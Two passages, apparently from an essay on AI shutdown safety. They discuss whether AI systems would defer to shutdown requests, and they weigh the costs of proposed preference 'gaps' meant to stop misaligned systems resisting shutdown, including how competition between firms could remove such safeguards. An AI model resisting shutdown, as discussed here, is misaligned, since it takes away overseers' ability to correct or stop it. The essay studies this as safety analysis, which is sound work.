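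Thorstad thinks an AI that cared about people's wishes would often take a shutdown request as a sign that carrying on was dangerous. Similarly, a dog may prefer to eat something it finds on the pavement, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models an AI that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can defer to that person, but argues that safety requires incomplete preferences as well.

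If clear instructions would prevent nine out of ten cases of resistance, the gaps would save only £2,000 a year and wouldn't be worth £7,000. But Thornley's proposal is meant for AI systems that have turned out not to care what people want, and the experiments don't show that such systems would follow clear instructions.

Who suffers the damage also matters. Suppose instructions don't help, and nine tenths of the £2 million in damage would fall on people outside the firm. The gaps would then save the firm £2,000 a year and everyone else £18,000. A firm that removed them would gain £5,000 a year over a rival that kept them, so competition could eliminate the gaps even though they saved far more in total than they cost.
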